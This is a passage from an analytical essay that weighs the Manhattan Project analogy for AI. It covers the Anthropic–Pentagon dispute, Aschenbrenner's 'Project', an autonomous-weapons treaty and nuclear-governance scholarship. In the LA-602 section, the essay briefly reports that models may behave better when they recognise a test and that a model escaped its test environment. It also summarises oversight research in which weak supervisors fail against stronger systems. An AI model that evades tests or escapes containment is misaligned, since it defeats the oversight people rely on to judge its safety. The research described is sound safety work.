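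The Truman scene is good support for the White House on that question, but only because the army already owned the bomb. Nobody in 1945 asked whether a supplier may refuse to sell for a particular purpose. Torenberg's thought experiment avoids this problem by making McBombalds the only company with a bomb, whereas Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. The history after the Truman meeting also counts against Torenberg's argument. In 1946 Congress put atomic weapons under a civilian commission by law, so the rules did not come from the president alone. Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that Congress has written no such rules for AI, and that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A company is a poor substitute for Congress, but allowing "all lawful purposes" sets few limits where the law has not yet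 been updated for AI.

In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. Anthropic asked for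 a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably grant one.

If Judge Lin is right, the closest episode in Oppenheimer's life is his 1954 hearing, when the government shut out an adviser whose opinions it disliked. If the appeals court is right, the case is about a supplier whose product might fail in use. Neither court has to rule on who should control a weapon as powerful as the one Torenberg imagines, so his question about who decides on its use would remain either way.

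### Aschenbrenner's road to The Project

Aschenbrenner answered that question two years before the dispute, in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays published in June 2024. His answer was mainly a prediction. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field) into the mainstream after years of talk in Silicon Valley.

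His argument extrapolates from the progress of OpenAI's models, which by his reckoning went in four years from the abilities of a preschooler (GPT-2) to those of a clever high-school student (GPT-4). The computing power used to train the leading models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together that makes about a tenfold gain each year and ten thousandfold over four years, before counting gains from tools and other ways of drawing out abilities the models already have. If the trend held, he thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Millions of copies could then automate AI research and produce superintelligence by about 2030.

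He expects superintelligence to make existing arsenals obsolete, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. China could close that gap by stealing a finished model, which is only a large file. In *Lock Down the Labs* he worried even more about stolen methods, which he thought could be worth as much to China as ten times the computing power, and he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He also sees security as a matter of safety, because a country that is one or two years ahead, rather than a month or two, has time to stop and check whether its systems are under control.

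His historical example for this step is graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and in the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work. Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi thought the idea absurd but eventually gave in. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no published American figures to correct the error, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their project.

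The story is weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner wants. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon traced the problem with graphite to impurities, and army officials judged that graphite of the necessary purity would cost too much. Germany also spent far less than the Americans did. Los Alamos is a better test of wartime secrecy. It had fences, guards and censored mail, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Aschenbrenner is probably right that a start-up can't keep secrets from a determined state, but the Manhattan Project also failed to do so.

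The last step is what he calls The Project. He argues that only a government can vet researchers, guard data centres and jail people who leak. Anticipating Torenberg's argument about command, he says no "random CEO" should hold power comparable to a nuclear arsenal, while courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that officials in Washington will ask around 2026 or 2027 whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project, and that it will start between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, without outright nationalisation, and to deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

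He knows that little was happening when he wrote, and he has a precedent in the slow start of the atomic bomb project. After Einstein's letter, Roosevelt's uranium committee gave Fermi only $6,000, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941, more than two years later. The precedent is accurate, but it makes his forecast hard to test, because official indifference in 2025 or 2026 could be the same kind of delay. The forecast can't clearly fail until the end of 2028.

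*Situational Awareness* also differs from most calls for an arms race in what it proposes for afterwards. Aschenbrenner hopes for a close alliance of democracies, modeled on the secret wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to pool their atomic work. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits of AI in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered nuclear energy to states that renounced the bomb. The United States would win the race first and negotiate afterwards. It was already the only country with the bomb when it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and that attempt failed because the Soviet Union preferred to build its own.

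*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast on different grounds. It argues that a government needs a secret project when a weapon depends on one hard step that the government can keep from its rivals. If AI turns out to be a general input, combined with other tools in thousands of products, the state can keep its military applications secret without controlling the whole industry, as it does with most military technology. The Project is therefore urgent mainly if a decisive superintelligence arrives suddenly from one training effort, as Aschenbrenner believes it will.

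### What Washington has called a Manhattan Project

American officials have adopted the Manhattan Project's name more readily than the plan. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported. The commission cannot fund such a program itself. It proposed that the government fund the leading AI and cloud companies through long-term contracts, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's comparison to Boeing than to Los Alamos.

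Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spoke in 2025 of "Manhattan Project 2". His department descends from the original project and owns the laboratory at Los Alamos. That November President Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission and compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order requires the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for speeding up research with AI. The programme involves partnerships with AI companies, but it doesn't merge them or relocate their researchers.

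As of December 2026, the period Aschenbrenner predicted for The Project has only just begun, and the project itself has not started. Private companies still build the most capable models. The government influences when they release some of them, so it has part of the control he predicted without the responsibility of running a laboratory.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that The Project would be dangerous even if it were competently run. Its giant data centre would be visible from space, and the Chinese government would have every reason to think that it faced permanent domination, or a disaster if the Americans lost control of what they built. China would therefore try to stop the work. It could corrupt a training run, launch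 a cyberattack on the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they want governments to make it explicit so that nobody tries for a monopoly. They also propose controls to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and investment in American chip-making. Their comparison is with the later Cold War, when both sides had the bomb and were afraid to use it.

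Aschenbrenner also expects sabotage and wants the government to defend the data centres against it. He and the three disagree about whether it could. The three have the stronger argument about provocation, because no president could now hide such a project from China as Roosevelt hid his from Germany. But their own plan has a weakness, because a state has to know how close its rival is before it can decide to attack, and progress towards superintelligence may give no signal as clear as a nuclear test. A government that guesses wrong might bomb a data centre unnecessarily or wait until it's too late.

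### Schallenberg's treaty

On 29 April 2024 Schallenberg opened a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, the largest yet held outside the United Nations, with 144 states and more than 1,000 participants. "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" he said, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*. He wanted states to agree on rules at once so that people, not machines, would keep deciding "who lives and who dies".

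Armies were close to fielding such weapons widely, and he thought rules would be much harder to agree on once they had. The atomic precedent is the failure in 1946 to agree on international control of atomic energy.

In his closing summary as chair, he asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that no one can use in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable, and to regulate the rest. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, describes near-universal agreement in Vienna that people must keep control of such systems. But the summary was not legally binding, because it was the chair's account of where opinion was converging rather than a negotiated treaty.

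The delegates also disagreed about where to negotiate. Government experts had been discussing the subject for ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member, including Russia and the United States, can block a binding rule. Most states in Vienna, including Austria, wanted to take the matter to the UN General Assembly. The United States, Britain, Japan and several others preferred to stay with the convention. The American and British governments also favoured voluntary limits, arguing that such weapons have legitimate uses under a responsible chain of command.

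Support for a treaty grew over the next two years. In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution that called on the convention's members to finish the elements of an agreement as a step toward negotiating one, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that said they were ready to start negotiations. In September 2026 the experts agreed on a text, though campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, listed the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

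The decision fell to the convention's review conference that November. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, proposed opening negotiations on rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that after a week of talks the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026. Activists say armies have already used drones that can strike on their own in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale, so countries still have time to act, but less than when Schallenberg spoke in Vienna.

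His allies could give up on consensus and write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because no country that has nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them, which Austria helped lead the campaign for and most UN members adopted. A ban on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia might still make such weapons harder to sell and to defend in public, but it would not bind two of the armies most likely to use them.

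## Whether the comparison fits

Each of these proposals requires AI to resemble the bomb in a particular way. Karp's arms race assumes a weapon that decides wars. The Project depends on a government being able to keep AI secrets, and a treaty depends on rival armies being able to recognise and check what it covers. AI could resemble the bomb in one of these respects but not the others, and whether its builders resemble the atomic scientists is a separate question.

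### Uranium, chips and copied models

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) is the fullest comparison of the two technologies in the Bulletin, the magazine that Met Lab scientists founded in 1945. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they start with a similarity they find encouraging. Both technologies depend on a scarce input, and whoever controls it has some say over who can build them. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make on an industrial scale. An advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

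That control weakens once a model exists. A state that gives another country a nuclear programme has to move reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders, where intelligence agencies can spot them. A model is a file, so once a company releases it openly, anyone can copy it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data. Windows on Theory cites Rhodes's estimate that stolen details about implosion and reactors probably saved the Soviet Union two years. Soviet engineers still had to make their own plutonium, but a spy who steals a finished model needs only the chips to run it.

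Klyman and Piliero also argue that AI has no line between civil and military use. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has arrangements with nearly fifty countries that rely on this. But a model that helps chemists find a drug may also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They are right about AI, but they make the nuclear line sound clearer than it is. The centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material, which is why governments have argued with Iran about them for more than twenty years. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and nobody has a comparable measurement for a model.

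The table below paraphrases their ten similarities and ten differences. The entries in a row are not pairs.

| Nuclear weapons and AI both | Only AI |
|---|---|
| pose catastrophic risks | is a general-purpose technology |
| have peaceful and harmful uses | is not highly regulated |
| give great powers an edge | offers advantages that don't level off |
| have led to arms races | is decentralised |
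| could leave rivals able to destroy each other | is often free for anyone to download |
| are useful to armed forces | has yet to kill people on a large scale |
| carry a risk of miscalculation | has the private sector in the lead |
| can revolutionise warfare | gains strength from other new technologies |
| are evolving quickly | can resemble human intelligence |
| can reach third parties | is becoming much cheaper |

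The entry on regulation is the most out of date. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. California adopted a law that September requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the US government now influences some releases. All this is far lighter than nuclear regulation, which forbids anyone to build a power reactor without a licence.

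The table's entry on cost is now only half right. Using a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, but the best models have become so expensive to build that few companies can afford to, so cutting-edge AI is also less decentralised than the table suggests. Private companies still lead, and AI still hasn't caused mass deaths. Among the similarities, mutual assured destruction never fit well. The nearest proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, involves sabotaging data centres.

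Klyman and Piliero doubt that anyone can contain AI for long, so they would rather limit what states do with it. They cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, the Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The naval agreement lasted, partly because each side could see the other's ships. But American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking promise within a few years, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme after signing the convention. If models are as easy to copy and hide as Klyman and Piliero think, governments will also struggle to check how others use them.

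The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat*, also from 2024, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any explosion. On this view, AI disrupts the systems people depend on through disinformation, polarisation and fake media, and the damage spreads in ways that are hard to predict. The essay warns that treating AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing catastrophe repeats the thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. The comparison fits how harm spreads but not its scale, since a nuclear winter could starve billions of people. The essay's argument about disinformation also gives no reason to worry less about losing control of a superintelligence.

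More recent Bulletin articles focus more on how AI might affect the people who control nuclear weapons than on whether AI is like the bomb. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing systems could speed up escalation in a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report that Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican in July 2026 urged world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI Power Trip* (2025) announced a year of work on how AI's developers are gaining control of government, energy and information. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, helped fund the work.

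### Builders with investors

The Manhattan Project had one customer, one goal and no investors. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (c. 2019), Martin and Halina listed the reasons it had worked. Physicists already understood fission, the technical problem was clear, and exile and war had brought the experts together in one country. The government spent about $30 billion in today's money, and everyone feared Hitler. Martin and Halina doubted that anyone would spend that much on one technical project in peacetime.

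They were wrong about the money, since the largest American technology companies put well over $300 billion into capital projects in 2025, much of it for data centres. They also thought a crash programme would be a risky investment while nobody understood the principles of intelligence, but the companies have made enormous progress without that understanding. The Los Alamos physicists knew why their bomb should explode before they built it, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it.

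Kim and Lesher's *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, published in July 2023, is the angriest version of the argument about motives. They wrote that refugees from the Nazis had raced to build a bomb before Hitler, whereas AI's builders were cashing in on a Silicon Valley fad in a "Manhattan Project of greed". They thought company heads had more in common with Teller, who promoted the hydrogen bomb and later wanted to use one to blast a harbour in Alaska, than with Oppenheimer. They likened Oppenheimer instead to the Google ethics researchers who lost their jobs after trying to publish a paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models. Google's stated reason was a breach of its rules on approving papers. Kim and Lesher compared this with the old conversation that Oppenheimer had only partly reported and that his accusers used against him.

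The Google parallel works well, but the word "fad" now looks wrong. The contrast between duty and greed also explains 1943 better than the months after Germany's surrender. Kim and Lesher are least convincing on self-improvement. They answer a technologist's remark that "nukes don't make stronger nukes" by pointing out that every hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off. That is true, but AI models now help design their successors, which no bomb ever did. The LessWrong essay *Notes on Dark Sun* prefers the comparison with the hydrogen-bomb years, for reasons that have less to do with morality. By then physicists were scaling up a technology that already worked, they were racing a communist rival, and computing power was a bottleneck.

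The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) updated the criticism in an October Financial Times article, which Al Bayan carried in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*. He points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not humanity, and that the existential danger arrived with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. He sees political economy as the main difference, because the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising and was funded first by the technology companies' own cash and now increasingly by Wall Street. In his newsletter issue *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, he adds a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

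This may be the most important difference between the two efforts, because it affects whether anyone can stop. Even so, past spending also created pressure to continue the wartime project. In May 1945, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, asked Szilard how he expected Congress to fund atomic research if the government had nothing to show for the money it had already spent. Tooze's "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" are also partly a legend. *Strange Stability* (2026) reviews a book of that name by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who describes Cold War experts advising the government, campaigning for arms control in public and working for weapons-makers in private. Today's AI executives may therefore resemble the scientists of the 1960s more than those of 1945.

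Tooze also suspects that the comparison comforts people, because everyone knows that the world survived the nuclear arms race. That may be true of politicians who promise a new Manhattan Project, but Roose found dread among the people at Anthropic who had read Rhodes.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command, safety and the Manhattan Project label itself. She finds the comparison of command useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies decide whether to release models that could harm millions of people, though that harm would come later, when users turn the models to cyberattacks or biological weapons. People have objected in both cases to leaving so much to one person, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. She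 concludes that the US government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of the hurry officials mean when they invoke the Manhattan Project.

In principle, a company head is easier to restrain than a president with a launch order. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and its board can dismiss its head. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days. Moving AI into a government programme such as The Project wouldn't solve Gibbons's problem, because it could give the decision to the president, who already controls the missiles.

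### Why people build what they fear

The comparison holds up better on the reasons people give for carrying on. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, read Rhodes's book to learn why scientists built something they thought could wipe out humanity, and found arguments "eerily similar" to those of today's AI developers. Two of these arguments are that discovery is inevitable and that the enemy will build it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, warned the British government that a bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still thought Britain had to have one, because Germany might be building its own and no shelter would protect people from it. James Chadwick, who later led the British team in the Manhattan Project, concluded in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to make the bomb. He began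 taking sleeping pills, and told an interviewer twenty-eight years later that he had taken them every night since.

Tallarita adds that states want such weapons as marks of national power, and that even people who understand a danger may not quite believe in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he thought it unlikely to happen. Tallarita admits to the same failing. He has worried about superintelligence since 2015, but the worry has not changed how he lives. He expects somebody will build superintelligence if it is possible.

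The argument from rivalry is in one way stronger now than it was during the war, because any AI company can try its competitors' latest models, whereas by 1944 the Los Alamos scientists were racing a German project that hardly existed. But Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb as a counter-threat, and a counter-threat works only if its owner controls it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one first gives no protection against someone else's. The bomb-makers' reasoning therefore applies much better to AI as a weapon than to AI that its makers can't control.

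In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) sees AI researchers raising alarms similar to those of the physicists, who recognized that the science was moving faster than society could set limits but lacked the authority to impose any. The comparison fits an employee like Coxon well, but not Amodei or Altman, who each have the authority to delay a model.

### The case for the Met Lab

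John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the university that housed the Met Lab, recommends the lab's scientists as a model in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. He draws three lessons from them. First, nobody can take back scientific knowledge, so those who have it must warn their leaders, as Szilard did in 1939. Second, governments can still regulate its effects. Third, civilians should decide openly how to use it. Some of the scientists had learned this from their own experience. James Franck, for example, had served in the German unit that brought chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War, and came to regret it deeply.

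Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government* recounts that Manhattan Project physicists in Chicago accepted a "moral responsibility" to inform the public and work for international supervision as early as 1944, in the Jeffries Report. They failed to prevent the surprise attack that the Franck Report had opposed. After the war they lectured, founded the Bulletin and helped to pass the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Hansen gives them some credit that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but their influence is hard to establish because deterrence and luck may explain as much.

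The Met Lab scientists are better models than Oppenheimer for AI researchers who want to influence policy, because they organised and asked for specific things. An AI scientist writing in Scientific American prefers Rotblat and Lise Meitner, who helped explain fission and refused to work on the bomb. Their example is clearer but harder to live up to. The Met Lab scientists had an advantage over AI researchers, since most of their work on the bomb was finished and speaking out put no product at risk. Hansen's third lesson is the hardest to apply to AI, because the Army's secrecy ended up under a law that Congress could write, while an AI company's secrets are its property.

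### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the nitrogen around them until the reaction spread across the planet. Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in the assumptions and judged such an ignition practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in the Los Alamos report LA-602, completed in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test.

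The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons radiate it away as they pass close to nuclei. The reaction can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed an extremely high rate, and the losses were still larger at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

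The seemingly narrow factor of 1.6 applies at a temperature about a thousand times higher than that inside an exploding atomic bomb. Reaching it would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball that large electrons would lose still more energy to light. The physicists still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their caution was reasonable. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted.

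The novelist Pearl Buck published the "three in a million" figure in 1959 after interviewing Arthur Compton, who had run the Met Lab. It does not come from LA-602, which contains no probability. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe rejected the story in the Bulletin in 1976, insisting that the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible and never had any odds to consider. PulseAugur's *AI researchers grapple with existential risk, drawing parallels to Manhattan Project* repeats the figure as a chance of extinction that one leader reportedly found acceptable. Even if Buck quoted Compton correctly, the figure was the highest risk he would accept, not a measurement of the actual risk.

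AI developers have no equivalent of LA-602. Amodei's 25 per cent is more than eighty thousand times Compton's limit, but it is a personal judgement about how things will go for civilisation, not the result of a calculation. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark has asked companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues tested how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in four games. Against a much stronger system, the supervisor succeeded about half the time in a debating game and less than 15 per cent of the time in the other three. These results are a start towards such an estimate, but nobody knows how well they carry over from games to a real superintelligence.

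The physicists could set an upper limit on the danger because they knew which processes could add or remove energy. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a model might go wrong. AI developers have the advantage that they can experiment on small models first, whereas nobody could test ignition on a small part of the atmosphere. But a larger model may have abilities that the smaller ones lacked, and it may recognise a test and behave better during it. Testing can itself be dangerous, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when a model escaped from its test environment.

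### What scholars have borrowed

Researchers who study AI governance use nuclear history more modestly than the speeches suggest. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. They cover the first years after the discovery of fission, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and the regulation of power stations. Hatz argues that most of these researchers use nuclear history as a source of concepts such as deterrence, as a record of failures, and as proof that governments have seriously considered very ambitious ideas. Most are not trying to copy a nuclear policy, so in Hatz's view critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology miss the point.

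The failures of the early nuclear era have been especially useful for thinking about AI. Ord (2022) studied Soviet spying and concluded, according to Hatz, that a leading AI project should not put off safety research until just before it succeeds, because rivals would be close behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. Other researchers say the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy because it suspected the plan would lock in American dominance. Aschenbrenner's plan would invite the same suspicion.

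Nuclear institutions transfer less well to AI. Many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of these stress that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Controlling chips looks more promising, though chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does little once someone has released a finished model. Klyman and Piliero hope that rivals will share safety technology, as the Americans did with the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Hatz cites research which found that such sharing requires more trust when the technology is more complex, because each side risks revealing something sensitive.

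Hatz's favourable verdict partly reflects how she chose the works. She included only those that set out to learn from the nuclear case and made recommendations, and people who thought the comparison useless would seldom have written such a work. Her narrower claim, that a precedent can teach something even where it doesn't fit, is still persuasive.

In several of the works, the lack of an AI catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima is an obstacle to international control, because governments don't agree about the risks of AI as they did about the bomb after 1945. Klyman and Piliero hope that policymakers will act without such a catastrophe. But Hiroshima did not lead to international control of the bomb in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, and one study in Hatz's review argues that it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb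 from spreading. The United States and China have no such shared understanding about AI.
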